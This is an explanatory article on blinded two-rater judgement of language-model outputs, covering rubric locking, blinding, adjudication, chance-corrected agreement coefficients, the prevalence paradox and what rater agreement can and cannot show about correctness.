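# Blinded two-rater judgement of language-model outputs against written rules: procedures, agreement measures and their limits

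## How outputs are judged blind against a written rule

Blinded two-rater judgement measures how often a language model answers correctly when no program can check the answers reliably. Two human raters read each output (one response from the model) without knowing which system wrote it. Each rater marks it correct or incorrect under a written rule that defines what counts as correct and that nobody may change once judging starts. A fixed procedure then settles their disagreements. Investigators usually also publish a statistic of how often the raters agreed, as evidence that readers can trust the labels. It is unclear how good this evidence is, because both raters can miss the same mistake and still agree completely.

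### The procedure in order

A medical study by Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, includes nearly every step of judging outputs blind against a written rule. It compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 questions of the kind patients ask about their lungs and breathing.

A panel of five clinicians first wrote a separate standard for each question: the points a complete answer must contain, the warning signs it must mention, the acceptable advice on how urgently to seek care, and the errors that could do harm. Writing the standards early also helped the team identify and drop ten candidate questions for which it could not establish a stable one. The team then locked the standards before any chatbot had answered, since an investigator who has already seen the outputs can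 unintentionally set a standard that favours a particular system.

Much of a good rule deals with awkward cases. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of automatic judges, instructs the rater to pass a response that contains at least one of the reference answers, to fail a refusal, and to leave extra claims unchecked unless they are nonsensical enough to spoil the whole response. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, also failed refusals. They judged an answer that said both yes and no by its predominant conclusion, and failed it if it had none. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, failed any answer that contained a major factual or safety error. An answer that gives the right fact but adds a false claim could therefore pass in one study and fail in another.

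Some teams make it possible to check that their rule has not changed since they froze it. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), which uses language models as raters, locks its rule with a SHA hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.

Next the investigators collect the outputs. Xiao and colleagues put every question to every chatbot twice, each time in a new conversation, and copied all 900 answers verbatim, including refusals. An investigator who did not score the answers removed model names, timestamps and platform-specific formatting, gave each answer a random code and shuffled the order. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, also put every answer into the same font and layout.

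Raters must not see the key that links codes to systems until they finish. Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, kept the key separate but used the same code letters for all 40 questions, so A always stood for GPT-5.3-mini. A rater who liked A's style could carry that impression from one question to the next, and the team acknowledged that style might reveal a model's identity. A new random code for each output would at least have prevented raters from using the letters to link answers from the same model.

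Raters often practise first. Xiao and colleagues' two physicians scored 70 answers to separate pilot questions, and the team then clarified ambiguous wording in the scoring manual and locked the manual too. Practice outputs should stay out of the study because the manual's wording has been adjusted to fit them. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) likewise excludes the items used to develop its rule from the sample used to check its labels.

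Each rater labels every output alone, and these labels are final. The protocol of *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark of serial drama, makes raw labels unchangeable. The two sets are compared only after the labels are final. Agreement must be calculated from these original labels, because labels reconciled through discussion always match. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators sorted 25 answers into corrected and not corrected, and they gave the same label to 84% of them before reconciliation. One counted 13 corrected answers and the other 11. The totals differ by two although the annotators disagreed on four answers, so comparing totals instead of individual labels can hide disagreement.

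The next step is adjudication, a fixed procedure that turns the raters' labels into one final label. In the lung study, a third, senior physician decided the most important disputes, such as whether an answer was acceptable at all, and the two raters talked through the smaller ones. The third physician saw both original ratings but still did not know which chatbot had written the answer. Finally, the team revealed the chatbots' identities and ran the analysis, using the adjudicated labels to compare the chatbots and the original labels to calculate the agreement statistics. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 88.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.3% and Grok 4.1 to 74.0%.

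### A running example

Suppose that raters A and B judge 200 answers under one written rule, with these results:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 170 | 12 | 182 |
| **A: incorrect** | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| **Total** | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Raters A and B give the same label to 180 of 200 answers and conflict on 20. Nobody directly observes prevalence, the share of answers that are truly correct. The estimate is 91% from A's labels and 89% from B's. After adjudication, it could range from 85%, if the adjudicator fails all 20 disputed answers, to 95%, if the adjudicator passes them all. If the adjudicator passes ten, the final labels are 180 correct and 20 incorrect, but nobody has rechecked the answers on which A and B agreed.

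Suppose someone carefully checks all 200 final labels against the rule and finds that 6 of the 180 passed answers were wrong and 1 of the 20 failed answers was correct. The true prevalence of correct answers is then 175 in 200, or 87.5%. Misclassification has two rates, one for each kind of mistake. The procedure passed 6 of the 25 wrong answers (24%) and failed 1 of the 175 correct ones (0.6%). When most answers are correct, passing just a few wrong ones can produce a high miss rate, even though only 7 of the 200 labels here are mistaken.

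Misclassification also distorts comparisons between systems, and here the reason for blinding becomes precise. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, worked out the effect for medical trials, and it carries over directly. Let φ be the share of wrong outputs that raters pass and θ the share of correct outputs that they fail. A system whose true share of correct outputs is *p* will appear to have a share of

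*p*(1 − θ) + (1 − *p*)φ.

If φ and θ are the same for two systems, subtracting one such expression from the other gives the true difference multiplied by (1 − φ − θ), so equal error rates shrink a difference but cannot create one. With both rates at 5%, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 18. With both at 15%, it appears as 14.

Raters who make errors at different rates for different systems can give equally accurate systems different scores. If two systems are each correct 80% of the time, and raters pass every correct answer but also pass 30% of the wrong answers from a system they admire and 10% from the other, the systems score 86% and 82%. Kahan and colleagues assume that blind assessors err at the same rates in both arms of a trial, and hiding the source does remove the most obvious cause of unequal rates. With language models it may not remove every cause, because blind raters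 will also pass more wrong answers from a system whose mistakes are harder to spot.

### What a rater can be blind to

The word "blind" means little unless a study specifies what the raters did not know. Most often, they did not know which system wrote each output. Removing the system's name leaves its style in place, and sometimes other clues as well. Wu and colleagues could not hide whether an answer was in English or Chinese. They also conceded that some models have a recognisable style, though they thought that having 6,600 responses made identification difficult.

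In an experiment, raters may also need to be blind to the condition, meaning the treatment that produced the output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a chatbot after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. The raters who later scored a sample of the resulting work knew neither the model nor the description, and had not seen the automatic judge's scores. However, they belonged to the research group and knew the project's general aims, so they were not fully blind to the hypothesis.

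Raters are hardest to blind to the hypothesis when they are also the authors. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, the two authors scored 4,134 responses without knowing which model wrote each one, but they knew what they had built the benchmark to find. Two outside raters also scored 191 of the responses, to test whether people who had not written the rule could apply it.

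The remaining things to hide from a rater are the other rater's label and the score of any automatic judge. A rater who sees either may be swayed by it, and any agreement would then partly measure deference. For *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context*, a human annotator therefore labelled 100 items without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts.

Instructions can also leak information to raters. An audit for *Cross-Task Dissociation* found that the prompt for its model raters included background that no human rater of the original psychological test had received. The team scored the same responses again without that background.

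### Two meanings of "independent"

Raters are independent of each other when each labels without seeing or discussing the other's labels. They are independent of the developer when they have no stake in the system or the study. Papers use "independent" for both, though raters can be independent of each other without being independent of the developer. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, four orthopaedic surgeons scored answers about knee pain, blind to the model and to one another's scores, but all four were co-authors and so had a stake in the study.

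A commercial interest is more serious. In the cancer study by Zhai and colleagues, three specialists scored five systems blind, and a product named HopeAI came first, with 82.0% for accuracy. HopeAI, Inc. is among the authors' affiliations. Blinding protects the scoring from that interest, but not earlier choices, such as which questions to ask and which rivals to include.

Medical trials sometimes separate the roles more strictly. *Approaches and processes for paediatric chest X-ray classification* describes a trial of shorter tuberculosis treatment for children in which experts at a university in Cape Town reviewed the X-rays independently of the London trials unit that sponsored the trial. The unit removed trial numbers and site details from the films and relabelled them.

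### A rule or a preference

A rater applying a written rule judges whether each output meets it, while a rater stating a preference chooses the better of two or more outputs. Raters can easily confuse these tasks when they see several answers together. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the model raters saw five answers to a question together, with instructions to judge each against the rule and not to rank them. All five answers can fail the rule, whereas a ranking puts one first even if all five are dangerous. Zhai and colleagues collected both scores under set criteria and a ranking from first to fifth.

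Preference judgements can use the same safeguards. In *DramaGrow*, five raters compared two versions of a drama, shown in random order with the source hidden. They chose one version or "hard to distinguish" and quoted a line as evidence. They had no standard of correctness, so the two misclassification rates have no clear meaning for their choices.

People's opinions of a system also depend on things other than its output. Morabito and colleagues gave some participants an inflated description of a chatbot and others an unduly modest one. Before using it, the first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the second at 4.79. The gap narrowed after participants did three tasks with the chatbot, but it did not close. The researchers are also concerned that such descriptions could affect the preference votes behind public leaderboards. This goes beyond what the experiment tested, because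 its participants knew which model they were rating, and a vote between two unnamed answers removes that cue.

Raters following a written rule may still have to rely on taste. The same team's raters scored made-up acronyms partly on how funny they found them, and they agreed much less on those scores than on their scores for images with a fixed target to match.

### Where the parts came from

The adjudication committee comes from trials of drugs and devices. It is a group of doctors who decide from the records, without knowing the treatment, whether a patient had a heart attack or some other event. Lopes and Wilson (2018), in *Clinical Events Classification*, date the practice to the 1940s and its present form to the 1990s. They cite a heart-drug trial in which 1,736 patients had a suspected heart attack. The committee disagreed with the doctors running the trial on 404 of them, finding 270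 heart attacks that the doctors had not and rejecting 134 that they had. Lopes and Wilson, who direct such work at Duke University's clinical research institute, count this as proof of the value of adjudication. The disagreements prove that a second look changes many labels, but counting them cannot show whether the new labels are better.

The practice of using a second reader comes from radiology. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) traces it to mass screening for tuberculosis in the late 1940s, when investigators comparing four types of chest image found that the readers varied more than the image types did. They advised that at least two people read every film independently. Similarly, if raters differ more than the chatbots they are judging, which chatbot wins may depend on who did the rating.

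The routine of coding separately, calculating agreement and then discussing the differences comes from content analysis, a method social scientists use to sort texts into categories under a codebook. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), the first two authors coded students' conversations with chatbots this way. They discussed each remaining disagreement with the transcript in front of them until they agreed, and no case took more than two rounds.

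In research on search engines, assessors mark documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. At TREC, an American series of evaluations that began in the early 1990s, they judged a pool of documents from many systems in order of document number, so that they could not tell how many systems had retrieved each one. Early experimenters found that assessors disagreed considerably but that the ranking of the systems hardly changed, which is a reason to worry less about disagreement. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) re-examines this finding for modern collections, which have shorter documents and four grades of relevance. Even where the finding holds, it applies only to rankings. Two raters can still reach different counts of one model's correct answers, such as 182 and 178 out of 200.

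## How agreement is calculated, and why the coefficients differ

In the running example, raters A and B gave the same label to 180 of 200 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.90. A third rater who passed every answer without reading any would agree with A on 91%, slightly more often than B does, because A passed 182 answers. When most outputs are correct, high agreement alone doesn't show that either rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

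Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement they would expect by chance. Most of their coefficients have the same form:

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Since *p*ₒ is the same for every coefficient, the coefficients differ only in how they define *p*ₑ.

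### Chance as labelling without looking

William Scott's coefficient pi, published in 1955, estimates chance agreement by assuming that both raters label at random, using each label at its overall rate. A and B together gave 400 labels, of which 360 (0.90) were "correct". Two random raters with that rate would both say "correct" on 0.90² = 0.81 of the answers and both say "incorrect" on 0.10² = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Pi is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.444.

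Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, differs only in that each random labeller keeps their own pass rate instead of sharing a pooled one. A passed 91% of the answers and B 89%, so *p*ₑ is 0.91 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.8198, and kappa is 0.445.

The difference is trivial here because A and B are about equally strict. Suppose instead that A passed 180 answers and B passed only 100, all of them among A's 180. They agree on 120 answers, or 60%. Pi is 0.05, but kappa is 0.20. If both raters had passed 140 answers and still agreed on 120, kappa would also have been 0.05. So kappa can rise because the raters differ in strictness, which is odd for a statistic that investigators cite as evidence that a rule is clear. This happens because Cohen calculated chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, and raters with different pass rates agree less often by chance.

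In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to more than two raters. His coefficient, Fleiss' kappa, uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each output. If two of three raters pass an answer, one of the three pairs agrees. The average share over all outputs is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ comes from the pooled labels, as in pi. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa with two raters equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

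Klaus Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 0.10 in the example. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of 400 differ. That is 2 × 360 × 40 / (400 × 399) = 0.1805, which gives an alpha of 0.446. Alpha would equal pi if the labels were drawn with replacement, so for two raters and a few hundred outputs the two are practically the same. Alpha's advantage is that it allows any number of raters and missing labels, and with a suitable measure of distance it also works for grades and numbers.

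In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these coefficients, James (2026) calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item. This is a mistake, since alpha matches Scott's pi, apart from a small correction for drawing labels without replacement. The difference is negligible in the running example, where all three coefficients are within 0.002 of each other, but for the strict and lenient raters above, alpha is 0.05 and kappa is 0.20.

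### Chance as guessing

A simpler assumption is that raters who do not know the answer toss a coin. With two labels they then agree half the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 whatever labels the raters used, and the coefficient is 2*p*ₒ − 1, or 0.80 in the example. Several people have introduced this measure under different names: Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954), Holley and Guilford's G-index (1964), and prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two labels it is only observed agreement rescaled, and the rater who passes everything scores 0.82 with A.

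The statistician Kilem Gwet refined the coin toss. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a rater labels some items with certainty, and correctly, and tosses a coin for the rest. Two raters agree by chance only when they agree and at least one of them has guessed. Given a guess, they agree with probability ½, so

*p*ₑ = ½ × (probability that at least one rater guesses).

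Because the labels don't show which were guesses, Gwet estimates the probability that a label was a guess from how evenly the raters spread their labels, using 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of "correct". This is 1 when the labels split evenly, as random guesses would, and approaches 0 when nearly all labels are the same. Chance agreement is half of this, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, and Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.878.

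From the same 200 pairs of labels, then, an investigator can report 0.44 or 0.88 and call either one "agreement corrected for chance".

Specific agreement measures how often one rater gives an output a certain label when the other rater has given it that label. It has no chance term. For "correct", A and B agreed on 170 answers and used the label 182 + 178 = 360 times, so specific agreement is 2 × 170 / 360 = 0.94. For "incorrect" it is 2 × 10 / 40 = 0.50, so when one of these raters marked an answer incorrect, the other did too half the time.

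These two figures also show what pi measures. Random labellers who say "incorrect" 10% of the time would have a specific agreement of 0.10 on that label, so A and B are (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.444 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For "correct", the calculation is (0.944 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), which is also 0.444. Pi (and, for raters of similar strictness, kappa) thus measures how much one rater's label helps to predict the other's, beyond knowing how common each label is.

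Some rules ask for a grade instead of a verdict, so a near miss deserves partial credit. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit by applying a penalty that grows in proportion to either the gap between two grades or the square of that gap. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that it needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of grades, rather than the 200 estimated earlier. For numerical scores, investigators often use the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the raters or noise. James lists six versions, and it matters whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of several. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 annotators graded search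 results from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, while the intraclass correlation for the average grade of a panel was 0.802. Both figures describe the same grades. By the standard formula for averaging, the average of three graders with a reliability of 0.571 each has a reliability of 3 × 0.571 / (1 + 2 × 0.571) = 0.80.

### The prevalence paradox

Now let A and B judge 200 answers from a weaker model, with these results:

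| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| **A: incorrect** | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| **Total** | 98 | 102 | 200 |

The two raters still disagree on 20 answers, and A is still the more lenient on 12 of them, but kappa nearly doubles.

| Measure | Stronger model (170, 12, 8, 10) | Weaker model (90, 12, 8, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
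| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | 0.444 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.445 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.446 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.878 | 0.80 |
| Specific agreement, "correct" | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Specific agreement, "incorrect" | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In what is now usually called the prevalence paradox, kappa is low even though the raters agree often. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to it in 1990, in a pair of articles titled *High agreement but low kappa*. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when raters differ in strictness.

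The prevalence paradox gets worse as models improve. Gwet derived a formula for kappa when two raters make mistakes independently and each is equally accurate on both kinds of item. The table below gives the resulting kappa for raters who each label 95% of outputs correctly. Their observed agreement is 90.5% in every row.

| Outputs that are truly correct | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement, "incorrect" |
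|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Kappa falls across the four rows because the mix of outputs changes, although the raters are equally careful throughout and the rule is no worse. The fall still reflects a real problem, because the label "incorrect" becomes unreliable. In the bottom row, only about one in six of the outputs that a rater fails is really wrong, and the rest are the rater's slips. Kappa depends on both the raters and the outputs, so two studies can compare their kappas only if their outputs are similarly mixed.

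*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports low kappas despite high agreement. The study used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two researchers judged 100 summaries. They agreed on 92% when judging whether the summarised harm appeared in the post, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. They agreed on 93% when judging whether the summary included the post's main harm, with a kappa of 0.190 and an AC1 of 0.923. In an earlier step, the team checked whether the model picked the right posts, using a sample deliberately balanced between posts the model accepted and posts it rejected. The raters agreed slightly less often on that sample, at 90%, but kappa was 0.783.

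Schmidt and colleagues encountered the paradox in one of their yes-or-no questions, whether a document fully resolves the search query. Annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, values close to those in the running example.

Researchers can also attribute too much of a low kappa to the paradox. Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026), in *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, compared a human coder with GPT-4o on whether comments reported a health improvement. The two agreed on 83.7% of 471 comments, with a kappa of 0.297. Ribeiro and Zutshi usefully report indexes of prevalence and rater bias beside each kappa, and they attribute the low value to prevalence, since about 90% of the comments were positive. But kappa was low partly because the agreement itself was unimpressive. A rater who answered "positive" every time would have matched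 the human on about 90% of the comments, more often than GPT-4o did.

### The dispute over the remedy

Gwet begins his case for AC1 with an example in which two raters classify 125 people. Both say "yes" to 118 and they disagree on the other 7. They agree on 94.4% of the cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance. Gwet considers this absurd. He thinks the mistake is treating every label as possibly random, when raters are plainly sure about most cases. He also simulated ratings in which 95% of the items were positive and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

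Investigators found this persuasive. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) count 3 citations of the 2008 article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They think a case study co-written by Gwet also helped persuade investigators. That study, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

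Vach and Gerke object to AC1 because Gwet's chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is also the probability that two random labellers *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. If observed agreement stays fixed as one label becomes dominant, AC1 rises while kappa falls. They also find the simulation result unsurprising. Gwet defined the true reliability using the same model of guessing from which he derived AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closest to it.

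Their most informative example has two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of cases. They must agree on at least 80% of cases, because each says "no" to only 10%. If they agree on exactly 80%, they never say "no" to the same case, and kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

In the running example, the rater who passes every answer unread has a kappa of exactly 0 with A but an AC1 of 0.90, higher than the 0.88 for B, who read all 200 answers. Rowe and colleagues had a similar result for three of the features they checked. One researcher had given every item the same label, so kappa was 0.000, while AC1 ranged from 0.680 to 0.858. A rater who never varies the label has given no evidence of being able to tell good items from bad, so 0 is a fair summary, although Rowe and colleagues describe kappa as collapsing in these cases.

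Much of the dispute depends on what raters do when they are unsure. If they choose pass or fail with equal probability, Gwet's model is reasonable, and lopsided labels do indicate little guessing. But raters who have just passed thirty fluent answers in a row will probably pass the thirty-first if they are unsure about it. Guesses of that kind make the labels more lopsided, so Gwet's formula gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when the true amount is higher. This habit seems more likely than random guessing when the outputs come from strong models, which makes AC1 a poor choice as the only statistic. Kappa is not a good choice either, because it assumes that raters label every output at random, which is equally unrealistic for careful raters.

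Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting specific agreement for each label alongside kappa. Printing the full two-by-two table goes further, since readers can calculate every coefficient from its four counts. Rowe and colleagues published three statistics for each question about their 100 summaries, which are enough to recover the counts. On whether the harm was really in the post, both researchers failed 2 summaries and disagreed on 8. On completeness, both failed 1 and disagreed on 7. The team reads the AC1 of 0.923 for completeness as strong reliability, but the researchers agreed on only one of the eight summaries that either of them thought incomplete. Specific agreement on "incomplete" was 0.22. In Gwet's table of 125 people, it is 0 for "no", which the raters never agreed on, even though overall agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94. If a study aims to count a model's failures, specific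 agreement on the failing label is the figure that matters most.

Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 might have a role of its own. Some investigators report both coefficients. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, does so because nobody has yet set thresholds for AC1. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but the four counts give more information in less space.

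### How precise the figures are

Two hundred double-rated answers are a sample, and kappa would have come out differently with another 200. A simple approximation to its standard error is

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the running example, the standard error is 0.0212 / 0.1802 = 0.118. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.445, or about 0.21 to 0.68. The full formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Brian Everitt published in 1969, also allows for uncertainty in the chance term and gives 0.24 to 0.65. The weaker model has the same number of answers and the same observed agreement, but the simple approximation gives it an interval of 0.72 to 0.88. The stronger model's interval is almost three times as wide because the denominator of its standard error is 0.18 rather than 0.50. In other words, nearly all the information about how well A and B recognise a wrong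 answer comes from the 30 answers that at least one of them failed.

Gwet's formula gives an interval for AC1 of only 0.82 to 0.93 in the running example. Gwet counts this stability in AC1's favour, but it is expected when one label is rare, because AC1 hardly reacts to that label.

Confidence intervals for kappa can be wrong for two reasons. First, software may offer a variance that holds only if the raters agree no better than chance. This variance is suitable for testing whether kappa is zero, but not for a confidence interval. Gwet notes that the variance Fleiss first proposed for more than two raters is of this kind. Second, the usual formula can underestimate the variance in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 20 items, the actual variance of kappa was 0.150, but the formula gave 0.031 on average, so the intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. With 100 items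 the formula was close to the actual variance, though kappa still had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across samples.

Many investigators calculate the confidence interval with the bootstrap instead of a formula. A program draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, returning each one before the next draw and keeping each answer's two labels together. It computes kappa, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. The bootstrap works for any coefficient, but it adds no information to the original sample. If wrong answers are very rare, some of the redrawn samples will contain none, and kappa is then zero divided by zero. Gwet had to fix such cases by hand in his simulation.

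If a study collects five answers to each question, the program should redraw whole questions rather than individual answers, because the five answers are likely to be similarly easy or hard to judge. Schmidt and colleagues treat each search query as one cluster in all their intervals for this reason. Their alpha of 0.571 has an interval of 0.535 to 0.604.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of raters. The interval from 0.21 to 0.68 applies only to A and B, and another pair's agreement could fall well outside it. Only a study with more raters can examine this, for example by leaving out each rater in turn and recalculating agreement. When Schmidt and colleagues did this with their 46 annotators, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single person was responsible for the result.

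By the simple approximation, two people would need to rate about 140 answers from the weaker model and about 1,065 from the stronger one to estimate kappa to within 0.10 either way. Published studies often use far fewer because their question is easier to answer. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, took its sample size of 59 from a published table, for a test with 90% power against a kappa of 0.50. Such a test can show that kappa is probably above 0.50, but not how far above. In the study by Rowe and colleagues, the two researchers compared their judgements of one feature, how severe a post's author thought the harm was, on only eight posts, and agreed on seven (87.5%).

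A team that cannot collect a thousand double ratings can pick outputs that are likely to be wrong, as Rowe and colleagues in effect did when they balanced their sample of posts. This gives a much better measure of how raters treat wrong outputs. But the resulting kappa applies only to the enriched sample, and will usually be higher than the raters' kappa on the benchmark itself.

### Where the labels and cut-offs come from

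Papers usually describe a kappa with an adjective from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline.

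The running example's kappa of 0.445 is "moderate", but its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial". Its AC1 would be "almost perfect" on the same scale. Wongpakaran and colleagues applied the scale to AC1, and many later authors followed them. Vach and Gerke say this should stop because the bands are meant for kappa and AC1 is usually higher, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. In the study of artificial joints, 0.80 or more nevertheless counts as "excellent" for either coefficient.

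Even for kappa, the adjective can depend on a few items. Ribeiro and Zutshi also compared their human coder with two models on whether a comment described the writer's own experience. GPT-4o disagreed with the human on 9 of 472 comments, for a kappa of 0.658 ("substantial"). GPT-4.1 disagreed on 3 of 471, for a kappa of 0.839 ("almost perfect").

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. In his textbook *Content Analysis* he advises researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. The single grades that Schmidt and colleagues collected fall short of both figures, which is why they based their analysis on averages and majority verdicts. Krippendorff at least gives a reason for having a threshold, which is that it should reflect how serious a wrong conclusion would be. This justifies a higher threshold for a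 study of medical advice than for one of film reviews, but it does not justify 0.800 in particular. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues (2021) to drop universal cut-offs and compare agreement with the agreement reached in a replication of the same task. This is more sensible for tasks that involve taste, but somebody has to pay for the replication.

A fixed cut-off also becomes harder to meet as models get better. If raters mark half of the outputs correct, they must agree on 90% of all outputs to reach an alpha of 0.80. If they mark nine in ten correct, they must agree on 96.4%. If they mark 99 in 100 correct, they must agree on 99.6%, so one disagreement in 200 outputs puts them below the cut-off.

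## What agreement can and cannot imply about correctness

Every coefficient so far compares one rater's labels with another's, not with the right answer. Inferring correctness from agreement requires further assumptions about how raters make mistakes. Some useful conclusions need almost no such assumptions, while others depend on assumptions that we cannot test using the raters' labels.

### A model of rater error

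If the written rule, applied perfectly, gives each output one true label, then each rater has two error rates, φ (the share of wrong outputs passed) and θ (the share of correct outputs failed). Youden's index, *J* = 1 − φ − θ, combines them. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the true labels, such as a rater who passes everything (φ = 1, θ = 0).

The assumption is weakest where the rule is vague. If the rule does not settle whether a half-right answer passes, neither label is a mistake. In the model, a mistake is also defined only against the rule, so raters who apply a bad rule perfectly would have error rates of zero. James warns that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement.

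### Disagreement sets a minimum, agreement sets no maximum

When two raters disagree about whether an output is correct, exactly one of them is wrong. Raters A and B disagreed on 20 of 200 answers, so their 400 labels contain at least 20 mistakes, an average of 5% per rater. In general,

average error rate = *d*/2 + *s*

where *d* is the share of outputs on which the raters disagree and *s* is the share on which both are wrong. The labels reveal *d* but say nothing about *s*. If A and B were right whenever they agreed, their average error rate is 5%. If they were wrong on all 180 answers they agreed on, it is 95%, and the table of counts would be the same. The imagined audit of the running example found seven mistakes in the final labels. If all seven were on answers where A and B agreed, the average is 8.5%.

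The minimum applies to the two raters combined. Rater A could have made all 20 of the known mistakes or none of them, but at least one rater must have an error rate of 5% or more.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applies the same kind of reasoning where nobody can look up the right answer. While juries deliberated, judges wrote down the verdict they would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of 271 cases, according to *Study: Juries often get it wrong*, a summary by the Innocence Project, which campaigns against wrongful convictions. If judges are at least as accurate as juries, then juries were wrong in at least half of the remaining 23%, and so were right at most 88.5% of the time. The published figure is 87%, which is what 77% agreement implies if judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, since 0.867² + 0.133² is about 0.77. If they tend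 to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower.

Disagreement can show that raters fall short of an accuracy standard, without any assumption that their errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' labels, including sets in which their errors are correlated. For example, if a team requires each rater to be at least 96% accurate, two raters who meet the standard can make at most 8 mistakes each on 200 answers, and so can disagree on at most 16. A and B disagreed on 20, so at least one of them misses the standard. Even complete agreement would not prove that either of them meets it, because both could make the same mistakes.

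### One table, many possible truths

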